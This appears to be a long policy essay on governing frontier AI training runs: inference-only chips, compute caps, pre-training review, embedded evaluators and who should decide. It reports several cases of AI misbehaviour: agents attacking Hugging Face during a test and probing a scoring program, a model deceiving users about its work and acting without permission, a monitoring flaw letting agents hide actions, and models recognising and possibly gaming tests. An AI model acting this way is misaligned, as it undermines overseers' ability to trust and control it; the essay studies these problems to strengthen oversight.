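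Human sources are also least reliable at small sites, where the technical methods are weakest. These sites employ few people, and a security service can choose them for their loyalty. Polygraphs would not solve this, because scientists have not established that they work as a screening tool. Whistleblowers make a large secret project riskier for the government behind it, but a rival can't infer from the absence of whistleblowers that no project exists.

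### The hardwired pause

In their working paper, Fithian, Holliday and their colleagues call the switch to inference-only chips a "hardwired pause". The switch would remove much of the need to monitor what new chips are doing. Governments would retire older chips as the inference-only ones became available.

An inference-only chip restricts the operations needed to change a model's parameters. The most extreme design builds one model's parameters permanently into the circuits. Taalas, a Toronto company, already makes a chip like this called the HC1, which contains a small Meta model with 8 billion parameters. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, Taalas claims the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as a leading Nvidia chip. Nobody had published an independent test when the article appeared.

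The HC1 shows that the idea works for a small model, but frontier models are far larger. At present, few customers want a chip that goes out of date with its model. The paper predicts that a pause would change this, because building a model into hardware is less risky when nobody may replace the model. But if researchers found a serious flaw in the approved model, a small add-on might not fix it, and the owner would then have to replace the chips, which would be expensive.

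Three of the authors say in Mint that such a pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, a requirement of 10²⁷ FLOP would drop to about 1.7 × 10²² in ten years, which sixteen H100s could manage in a month. If it fell by a factor of only 1.5 a year, it would drop to 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and even 1,000 H100s would need well over a year. A ten-year pause is therefore plausible only if research slows sharply along with chip production, or if governments find and retire nearly all the old chips.

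Retiring the old chips also takes time, because they have to keep serving customers until there are enough inference-only chips. Until then, inspectors would need the same registries and checks as under any other pause. Fithian admits that these tools will probably take some time to become reliable, but he is reassured that a violation that advanced the frontier would tie up a huge number of chips for months. That is true at the start of the pause, but less so each year that methods improve.

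The authors also acknowledge that countries might not sustain the pause without a thorough census of existing chips, and that the companies whose models go into the new chips could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stop them. They suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. Inspectors would have to check training there, so the problem Lui describes would remain, but only at a few sites.

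Holliday argues that inference-only chips would also block recursive self-improvement that relies on training new models, whether people or AI systems tried to train them. But the chips could still run large numbers of AI systems researching methods to use after the pause, although these systems couldn't test the methods in large training runs.

### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar measurement problem in early 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The United States asked for seven inspections a year, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The two countries eventually left underground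 tests out of the treaty.

Eleven years later, in July 1974, the two countries' leaders, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons (equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT). Like a compute cap, it limited a physical quantity that outsiders could estimate but not measure exactly.

They estimated it from the strength of the seismic waves:

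seismic magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(explosive yield)

The value of b is roughly 0.8, and a depends on the rock under the test site. Waves from the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan weakened less on the way than waves from the American site in Nevada, so the same explosion produced a higher reading. If analysts ignored a 0.3 difference in magnitude, a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 350 kilotons.

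In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. Many seismologists disagreed, and in 1988 the congressional Office of Technology Assessment found the pattern of Soviet tests consistent with compliance. That year each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, using a cable in the ground that the shock wave crushed as it spread. A new protocol in 1990 gave each side the right to measure the other's tests this way if they were expected to exceed 50 kilotons, and the treaty came into force that December.

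For most of those sixteen years, both governments said they were keeping to a limit that neither had ratified. They argued over whether some tests had been twice the permitted size. They had also agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations. A compute cap could survive similar uncertainty if its drafters set it well below the level they feared. But governments would probably tolerate less doubt about whether others were keeping to it, because an oversized training run might give a country a large advantage, while a somewhat oversized bomb test gave it little.

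Seismographs could detect large nuclear tests from thousands of kilometres away, and each superpower tested at only a few sites. A training run sends out no comparable signal. A satellite may show that a data centre exists, but not whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. Checking a compute cap would therefore require access to hundreds of buildings from the first day, whereas compliance with the test-ban treaty was checked without on-site measurements until 1988.

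## Independent review before training starts

Even if inspectors can measure a training run, they can't tell from its size whether the model will be safe. The independent review that OpenAI suggested in 2023, alongside a limit on compute growth, would have to assess that.

A pre-training review is an independent assessment that a developer must pass before starting a large training run. "Pre-training" here refers to when the review happens, and the review can cover all the training that follows, including reinforcement learning. Testing before release happens months later, when evaluators examine the finished model to help decide whether customers may use it.

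A review just before release comes too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. A thief could steal a new model's parameters as soon as they exist, and a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

Reviewing before training is difficult because the model does not exist yet. Reviewers can test the developer's previous model, some small experimental models and the computer systems that will contain the new model, but they have to infer the rest.

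Reviewers would have to infer less if they made their strictest decision partway through training. During pre-training, a model only predicts text and can't affect the outside world unless someone connects it to tools. During reinforcement learning, it often runs code and uses software. Reviewers could therefore let pre-training go ahead, test the result, and then decide whether reinforcement learning may begin. This would work well against a model that misbehaves but less well against theft, because a thief could add post-training with a small fraction of the original compute. A company that had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on pre-training would also press hard for permission to continue.

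### What a reviewer can examine

Planned compute is the easiest thing to check. A company has to reserve chips months ahead, and reviewers can estimate the total compute by multiplying the number of chips by their useful speed and the length of the run. But total compute is only a rough guide to what the model will be able to do, as GPT-5 showed.

Developers get a better guide by training a series of small models, fitting a scaling law to the results and extending the curve to the planned size. OpenAI used this method to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But GPT-4 reversed the trend on one reasoning test where larger models had previously done worse than smaller ones.

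Abilities are harder to forecast than loss partly because many tasks have a lot of steps. If a cyberattack takes 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and the model has an independent chance p of succeeding at each, its chance of completing the attack is p⁵⁰.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 50 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |

A forecaster who predicted a 98% success rate for each step when the true rate was 99% would be off by one percentage point on each step but by about 24 points on the whole attack. Some researchers argue that sudden jumps in ability come mostly from this kind of all-or-nothing scoring, and that the underlying skills improve smoothly. If they are right, forecasters can track those skills instead, but reviewers mainly want to know whether the attack would work.

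More generally, in 2025 Nicholas Lourie and colleagues examined published attempts to relate small models' losses to larger models' scores on particular tasks, and found a close fit to a simple trend only 39% of the time.

Forecasts of OpenAI's perplexity measure would have to be very precise, because a 1% error would be about a third of the drop from 0.70 to 0.68 that Pachocki is watching for. OpenAI measured its published scores on its own private code, so outsiders can't reproduce them. A reviewer could reproduce them by working inside the company, or could instead keep a secret collection of text and test every company's models on it.

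Forecasters have recently underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. Many were surprised by METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Anthropic's unreleased models made the acceleration much easier to see, so a reviewer who knew only the public models would have started from an estimate that was too low.

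Tests of the previous model give reviewers some evidence, but a successor can behave worse. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release, was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and more often continued a task without asking the user for permission. A reviewer who had approved its training based on GPT-6 Astra's results would have misjudged both behaviors. OpenAI hopes to reuse the same base model for further reinforcement learning, which suggests that it blames the later stages of training for these problems.

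Security, containment and monitoring are better subjects for an early review because they exist before the model does. Reviewers can test them by trying to copy an existing model's parameters or break out of the training environment. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape.

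Outsiders have already found such weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

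Tests that find no escape attempts would not rule out many attempts during training. If reviewers watched 3,000 test sessions and saw none, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one in 1,000. At that rate, a reinforcement learning run with a million sessions could still contain up to about 1,000 attempts. This estimate assumes that the new model behaves like the one in the tests.

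Reviewers can also check that the developer has written down precise conditions for stopping. In August OpenAI set a rule that staff should pause an activity if it triggers one of the monitoring system's most serious alerts and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, before the rule existed, staff had investigated a genuine warning about the agents that later attacked Hugging Face, and let the test continue. A reviewer could easily run a drill to see whether staff follow the new rule.

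### How regulators license drugs, reactors and aircraft

Regulators in other fields also decide on products that nobody has yet used at full scale. In the United States, a company must send the Food and Drug Administration its animal test results, manufacturing details and a trial plan before it first tests a new drug in people. It must then wait 30 days, during which the agency can block the trial. The first trial usually involves a few dozen people, and larger ones follow only if the results are good enough.

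Drug trials start small and stop between stages, which is a sensible model for AI. But they also show how badly tests on a substitute, such as animals, can mislead. In 2006 six healthy men in London received a new antibody, TGN1412, at a dose 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in animals. All six suffered organ failure, though they survived. The researchers had given the men the drug minutes apart, and regulators afterwards advised waiting to see how the first volunteer reacted before treating the next.

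The analogy with drug trials fails because a drug stays the same molecule throughout its trials, whereas training changes a model continually. Unlike a drug, a model could also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or escape and harm people outside the test.

Reactor licensing is closer to pre-training review because an operator needs permission before it builds. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can now grant a combined licence, under which the operator agrees in advance on the inspections and tests it must pass before loading fuel. A reviewer could likewise approve a training run on condition that the developer passes tests along the way.

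The main difference here is that engineers can calculate much of a reactor's behaviour from its design, but nobody can do the same for a large neural network. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that arguments about AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Nuclear reviews are also very slow by AI's standards. NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million preparing its first design application, and the Commission took about three and a half years to review it. By comparison, most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old.

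Aircraft certification mostly resembles testing AI models before release. The Federal Aviation Administration examines a design on paper and then in test flights before airlines may carry passengers on the aircraft. A manufacturer doesn't need a certificate to build a prototype, though it needs special permission to fly one. The regulator can also assume that each aircraft produced will fly much like those it tested, while an AI company's next model may not resemble its last.

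The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of treating a new product as a small change to an old one. Boeing had the plane certified as a version of an aircraft that had been flying since the 1960s, and its own employees did much of the checking on the regulator's behalf. New software could push the nose down when a single sensor failed, and it contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. An AI company that called its next model a routine update would be asking for the same kind of trust.

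### A hypothetical review

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five times as much as Grok 4, over 100 days. At Grok 4's cost per operation, the run would cost about $2.5 billion, or $25 million a day. The company files its plan four months early, while the chips are still doing other work, so that they don't sit idle during the review.

In the filing, the company gives the total compute for every stage of training, the sources of the data and the results of tests on its previous model. It describes who can access the parameters, how it will contain and monitor the new model, and when it will stop training. It also forecasts the new model's score on a set of dangerous tasks, with a range.

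Six reviewers then spend four months on the evidence. To test the company's forecasting, they ask it to train a model with 1% of the planned compute, roughly the amount used for GPT-4, and to predict the model's score beforehand. They try to break the containment, and they give the previous model extra training designed to bring out dangerous skills. One reviewer writes the strongest case for refusing permission, and the company has to answer it.

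An independent review needs a standard for its decision. The AI Futures Project gives the example of requiring a company to impose less than a 1% existential risk per month. If the risk stayed at 1%, it would compound to about 11% in a year. The group would ideally regulate by assessed risk, because companies would then have a reason to choose safer methods even if they were less efficient. But it admits that the assessments are subjective. Two honest reviewers could easily differ by a factor of ten, so under a rule based on a single percentage, the result would often depend on who did the review. Conditions that anyone can check, such as isolation from the internet and a maximum score at each stage, are easier to enforce.

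In this example, the reviewers approve the run on condition that it stops for tests each time the compute used doubles, starting from the predecessor's total. OpenAI's first safety framework used the same interval, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, though it counted effective compute. Longer gaps are risky because abilities can emerge between tests. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* points out that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. A reviewer who tested this model only at the end could miss a change of that size.

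If the previous model used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the schedule might look like this. The scores are invented.

| Day | Compute used so far (FLOP) | Forecast score on dangerous tasks | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5–15% | 9% |
| 40 | 10²⁷ | 10–25% | 38% |
| 80 | 2 × 10²⁷ | 15–35% | not reached |
| 100 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 20–40% | not reached |

Better methods would bring the tests forward. If the company's methods had become three times as efficient since its last model, checks based on effective compute would fall on about days 7, 13, 27 and 53. Reviewers should give each model some extra training before testing it, because a partly trained model usually performs worse than one that has completed a shorter run.

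On day 40 the score is well above the forecast, so the company saves the parameters and stops training. The reviewers reopen the case and first ask why the forecast failed. They might then let the company continue with stronger security and a revised forecast, or they might make it end pre-training. Either way, the company needs a new decision before reinforcement learning, and by then the reviewers can test the model itself.

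The reviewers' pay would add little to the cost of the project. Six reviewers at $500,000 a year each would cost about $1 million for four months. But a 30-day interruption that left all the chips idle would cost $750 million, so companies will want to know in advance how long a reopened review can take and whether they can use the chips for something else in the meantime.

### What companies do now

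No outsider has this kind of control over training at OpenAI or Anthropic, but the companies have adopted parts of the procedure themselves. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers' policies typically include tests during training and conditions for halting development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" capability level, even if the company does not plan to release it. OpenAI's leaders decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

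OpenAI went further in September, when it said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning. A safety case for training is harder to make because the developer has to defend a process before seeing its result.

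卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes a procedure in which the training team writes its case, then a colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it and estimates the risk separately. The team has to reply. Senior research and safety leaders and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. If someone discovers a flaw that undermines the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company is supposed to pause every run that relied on that case. Auditors should have enough access to check the evidence.

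This is a serious internal procedure, and the individual vetoes make it harder for one enthusiastic executive to push a training run through. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and some technical staff, and doubts that the full list would make a convincing case for a sufficiently advanced AI. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. Under them, OpenAI could therefore begin pre-training a much larger model without writing a safety case. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with American and European AI rules, mainly covers models it has already deployed.

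Anthropic will decide in January whether to begin training its next model. This resembles a pre-training review, except that the company will be judging its own work. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Small-scale research continues while training is delayed, so the company can still run the experiments needed for a good forecast.

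### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could bring these internal procedures closer to independent review. Amodei wants them to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess the training process as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

The arrangements so far are small:

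| Evaluator | Company | Team or length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI | one researcher each, three weeks | monitoring of agents |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | six people, four months | whether models secretly work against their developers |
| Transluce | OpenAI | six weeks | quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| METR | Anthropic | six researchers | safety practices and risk |

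OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire on 16 November, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside neural networks, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR will choose its own priorities within that run, but it had asked for a much broader survey.

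Altman had promised access like an employee's. thezvi considers the evaluators good choices and their work useful, but says their access falls far short of that. They can't read the company's internal chat, they can talk only to certain people, and their projects are short. None of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mikita Balesni, who has since left the company, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary, given Altman's promise. OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase, so the access may improve. For now, the evaluators couldn't do the hypothetical review because they have no say in whether a run begins.

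Anthropic's evaluators appear to have more freedom. But thezvi thinks neither company gives the full access it promised, partly because even well-meaning companies have valuable secrets to protect.

Access also isn't enough if nobody has to act on the findings. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, 31 of its supervisors' warnings about its safety and soundness were still unresolved. The supervisors had found many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them.

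### Amodei's first three principles

In November, Amodei proposed five principles for a law on frontier developers. The first three would create a version of pre-training review, and the other two concern the waiting period and capability limits.

The first proposal would require a company to assess the risks of a new frontier model when training starts, before internal use, and before release. Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for regular risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator, whereas the new proposal ties an assessment to the start of training.

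Under the second principle, a government agency or an approved outside body would test and audit the models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could stop its release, its internal use or its training. The third principle would give embedded evaluators nearly the same access as employees to check what the company had written.

As Mynavi News describes Amodei's plan, a company would have to assess the risk before training but would not need a permit, so the authorities would have to step in to stop the training. If the reviewers are slow, a company under a permit system has to wait, whereas under Amodei's plan it could start training before anyone had read the assessment properly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a similar weakness in a framework for testing before release. The evaluator can't block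 a model, and the developer may release it if the government misses a deadline, so the strength of the requirement depends on the agency's capacity to finish in time.

thezvi supports all three principles but asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they were adequate. He thinks a company that wanted to game them could do so easily. As evidence he cites Anthropic itself, which wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and kept a separate one that it takes more seriously. Embedded evaluators might notice the difference between what a company files and what it does, if they can see enough of both.

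### Models that recognise tests

All these procedures depend on tests, and a model may behave better when it recognises one, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked language models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. For a randomly chosen pair of one test and one ordinary conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are far more capable, so reviewers should assume that these models can often tell when they are being tested.

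A model that recognises a test won't necessarily cheat on it, but reviewers can't dismiss the possibility, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how a test's scoring program worked.

Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track how often models recognise tests and set levels at which training must stop. The company also advises against letting automated graders see a model's chain of thought, because training could teach the model to hide its reasoning. Reviewers can supplement tests with records of ordinary internal use, where a model has fewer signs that it is being tested. Apollo Research will do some of this at OpenAI, examining whether models have tried to subvert their developers during everyday work.

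The problem is worst for alignment tests. Extra training can often bring out a skill that a model hides by failing a hacking test on purpose, but reviewers may find nothing unusual in a model that behaves well only because it suspects a test. If they can't rule this out, they have to rely more on containment, as OpenAI says it does during training.

### Secrets, staff and money

Companies worry that evaluators will carry valuable information to rivals. During their pilot at OpenAI, the METR and Redwood researchers had escorts and used company devices that never left the building. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the researchers were not free to say that it had done so. Apollo got better terms. OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain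 how any removals affect its conclusions.

Secrecy hinders public scrutiny more than it hinders the review itself. The public version of METR's report on Anthropic left out some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk, so readers can't judge those findings for themselves. But a reviewer with the power to stop a training run could read such findings and act on them without publishing any trade secrets. Companies could still ask for rules about where reviewers may work next.

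Finding enough reviewers is harder. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell said of METR's team at Anthropic, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects such a team to spend most of its time keeping up with the company's documents, and points out that large banks have far more examiners, with decades of practice.

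He is probably right about auditing a whole company, but reviewing individual runs is a smaller job. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. If each started four large runs a year, and each review took six people four months, the reviews would require 40 full-time reviewers. Checks during the runs might double that. Anthropic alone is moving more people than that into safety and related work. Recruiting reviewers would be difficult because most qualified people already work for the companies, which can pay them far more than a public agency could.

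The companies also choose and sometimes pay their evaluators. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will fund the work directly, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide). The two firms run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet. Goodfire's position at OpenAI is also awkward, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers and OpenAI reportedly once considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

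Neither arrangement necessarily makes an evaluator lenient, and outside experts can be useful even as contractors. But an evaluator that hopes for more work has a reason to avoid delaying a $2.5 billion run. Anthropic is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, though Anthropic would still choose whom to let in. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with so few developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Companies could still pay for it through fees. Drug makers and nuclear operators already fund much of their regulators' work this way, but they can't switch to another regulator after a bad result.

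## Whether company leaders should make the decision

For now, the leaders of a few companies decide when each large training run begins. The open letter of 2023 objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". Taken literally this is a weak objection, since nobody elects surgeons or airline pilots either. But there is a better argument behind it:

1. Training much more powerful AI imposes a serious risk on people who have not agreed to it.
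2. Those who impose such a risk on others must answer to them for it.
3. The leaders of AI companies do not answer to the people they put at risk.
4. So the decision should not be theirs alone.

The conclusion is compatible with companies having a say, as long as someone else has one too. The letter was vague about who else should be involved. It said that developers should build more powerful systems only "once we are confident that their effects will be positive" (quoted in Fortune, 2023), but never explained who "we" are.

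### Imposing risk on other people

Anthropic's own prospectus supports the first premise. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, the company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its work on more advanced models could make harm more likely. Lawyers list even unlikely dangers in a prospectus, so the warning isn't a forecast. Still, a company that tells investors about a risk can't easily tell everyone else that it is imaginary. Customers may accept some of the risk when they sign up, but most people exposed to an escaped model would not have agreed to any of it. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible should reject the argument at this premise.

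Drivers also endanger people who haven't agreed to it, and banning every such risk would make ordinary life impossible. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson addressed this problem in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He argued that each person has a right not to be exposed to risk, which others may override only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly meets this standard, because most people both impose the risk and benefit from the roads, and drivers don't write the traffic laws. Frontier AI might meet it too if its benefits were large and widely shared, but the companies currently write most of their own rules.

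The second premise is a narrow version of the all-affected principle. Robert Dahl stated in *After the Revolution?* (1970) that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. He also denied that a giant corporation was a purely private enterprise. Robert Nozick replied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that if four men propose to a woman, her choice affects all of them, but the five shouldn't vote on it. Nozick is right that being affected isn't enough to give someone a vote. But the second premise covers only serious risks of harm, and people have a claim not to be killed, while the suitors have no claim to be married.

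Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle must include everyone who might possibly be affected, because who is affected depends on what the decision-makers choose. That could mean nearly everybody in the world, and it plainly does when the risk is human extinction. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so an elected American president doesn't answer to most of the people at risk either.

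The argument applies more strongly to a decision to speed up than to one to slow down. A company that postpones its own training run creates no new danger, so Anthropic needed no public mandate for its six-week delay. Most of us think it is worse to endanger someone than to delay a benefit, even though, as Bostrom stresses, some people may die waiting for a cure. An agreement among the leading developers, which OpenAI suggested in 2023, is a harder case because it could determine the pace of progress for smaller rivals and customers who had no part in it.

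### Elected, accountable, competent or disinterested

The argument against letting unelected company leaders decide depends on accountability, and elections are one way to provide it. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane defined accountability in 2005 as a relationship in which some people have the right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose penalties if they haven't. Being elected, accountable, competent and free from conflicting interests are different qualities, and few people who might decide on a compute limit have all four.

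| Who decides | Elected | Accountable to the public | Competent on AI | Free of conflicting interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator with no technical training | yes | yes, but slowly | no | partly |
| Head of an AI agency modelled on a central bank | no | yes, through elected politicians | yes | mostly |
| Founder of an AI company | no | barely | yes | no |

A senator elected in November 2026 will not be up for reelection until 2032. Companies now replace their best models every few months, so voters could punish a senator's bad decision only long after it had taken effect. The senator would also need advisers, many of whom would come from the companies.

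An unelected official can have legitimate authority, as Ben Bernanke did when he chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014. The president nominated him, Congress questioned him regularly, and the Senate confirmed him for a second term with thirty senators opposed. Congress set the bank's goals, and Bernanke and his colleagues chose the interest rates. Politicians could divide the work on AI in the same way, by deciding how much risk is acceptable and leaving specialists to set the compute threshold. Bernanke has since joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. He is presumably as knowledgeable and honest as before, but no public body confirmed him for that job.

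A founder may sincerely want to slow down and still have strong financial reasons not to. Anthropic's seven founders own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the price of its November share offering, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). A 10% fall in the share price would cost them about $15 billion together. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that they have pledged 80% of their shares to charity. They would still keep more than $4 billion each on average, and a fall in the share price would also reduce the value of their donations.

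Anthropic also has $895 billion in purchase and lease commitments, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). About $70 billion of that is due within a year, roughly a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments even before it sold the shares, so it could afford to pause for some months, but a pause of several years would be much harder.

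A conflict of interest does the most damage when nobody has set in advance what would trigger a decision. Scott Alexander made this point in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), his response to OpenAI's essay. He imagined ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists wanted once climate change became a real threat. The company would decide when that was, and its profits would tempt it to wait for better proof. He suggested that OpenAI publish firmer triggers for its promises, perhaps with outside help.

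### Whether competence matters more

Some people who read the letter in 2023 thought it objected to the wrong thing. In their view, technology leaders often have better judgment than elected politicians, and although leaders should ideally be both competent and elected, competence matters more. A badly set cap could do a lot of harm while adding little safety, and very few people in government then understood how a neural network works.

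Joseph Raz's theory of authority gives this objection some philosophical support. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgment. David Estlund answered arguments of this kind in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He called it a fallacy to infer that experts should be in charge because they know more, since being correct does not give a person the right to rule.

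Even on Raz's view, it matters what the experts are good at. An engineer can estimate how likely a model is to escape, but engineering knowledge isn't enough to decide how much risk a healthy 20-year-old should bear so that a sick 70-year-old might get a cure sooner. The companies also admit that their technical knowledge has limits. Anthropic says in its prospectus that models may recognise its tests, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Competence is a good reason to consult company scientists and to pay public reviewers well, but it doesn't show that the scientists' employers should make the final decision.

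### Whether research is a private matter

Companies normally choose their own research, and the public doesn't vote on which molecules a drug maker should study. If every project that might change people's lives needed public permission, inventors would spend years seeking it, and prejudice could stop unpopular work.

This objection is strong against public control of AI research in general, but much weaker against control of the largest training runs. A drug maker chooses its molecule but must satisfy a regulator before testing it on people, because the risk then falls on others. The Future of Life Institute said that its pause concerned "a very small pool of actors" and did not imply a halt to all AI research. Two months later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) made a similar distinction. It would have let companies and open-source projects work below a significant capability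 threshold without licences or audits, but said that the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight".

The line is harder to defend when a limit has to fall each year as methods improve. A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP applies to many developers whose models endanger nobody on their own. These developers could fairly ask why they should answer to the public for a risk they impose only collectively, if at all.

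### Whether governments would do worse

People who distrust company leaders may have even less reason to trust politicians. In 2023 some readers feared that the letter would give governments large, vague powers that corrupt or ignorant officials would misuse. They said that one could at least argue with company leaders. Governments are also slow. In Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who takes a day to say hello.

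Governments also have their own interests. They want AI for their armed forces, and Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon this year over military use (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). A government that controlled every large training run could demand the models it wanted and refuse permission to companies that had offended it.

These are good reasons not to let a government decide alone, but the argument doesn't require that. A large run could need the consent of both the company and a public reviewer. Suppose each would wrongly approve 20% of dangerous runs and wrongly refuse 20% of safe ones, and their mistakes were independent. Both would approve only 4% of dangerous runs, but at least one would refuse 36% of safe runs. Requiring both approvals therefore makes sense when a mistaken approval is far worse than a mistaken refusal. In practice, the mistakes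 wouldn't be fully independent, because both sides would rely on some of the same tests.

Narrow powers are also harder to abuse. If an agency can only stop training runs above a published threshold, and must state reasons that a court can review, it has less leverage than an agency that can do whatever it thinks safety requires.

### OpenAI's board crisis

If a company's own institutions could hold its leaders to account, outsiders would have less reason to intervene. OpenAI became a test of this on 17 November 2023, when the board of the nonprofit that controlled it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. On paper the board was a strong check, because it had a duty to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors, and its independent directors held no shares.

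More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's main investor, offered them jobs. Many employees also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

A law firm that reviewed the events found in March 2024 that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led to the dismissal. But the episode still shows that the legal power to dismiss a leader is of little use when the staff can leave and take most of the company's value with them. A board that wanted to stop a lucrative training run would face the same threat.

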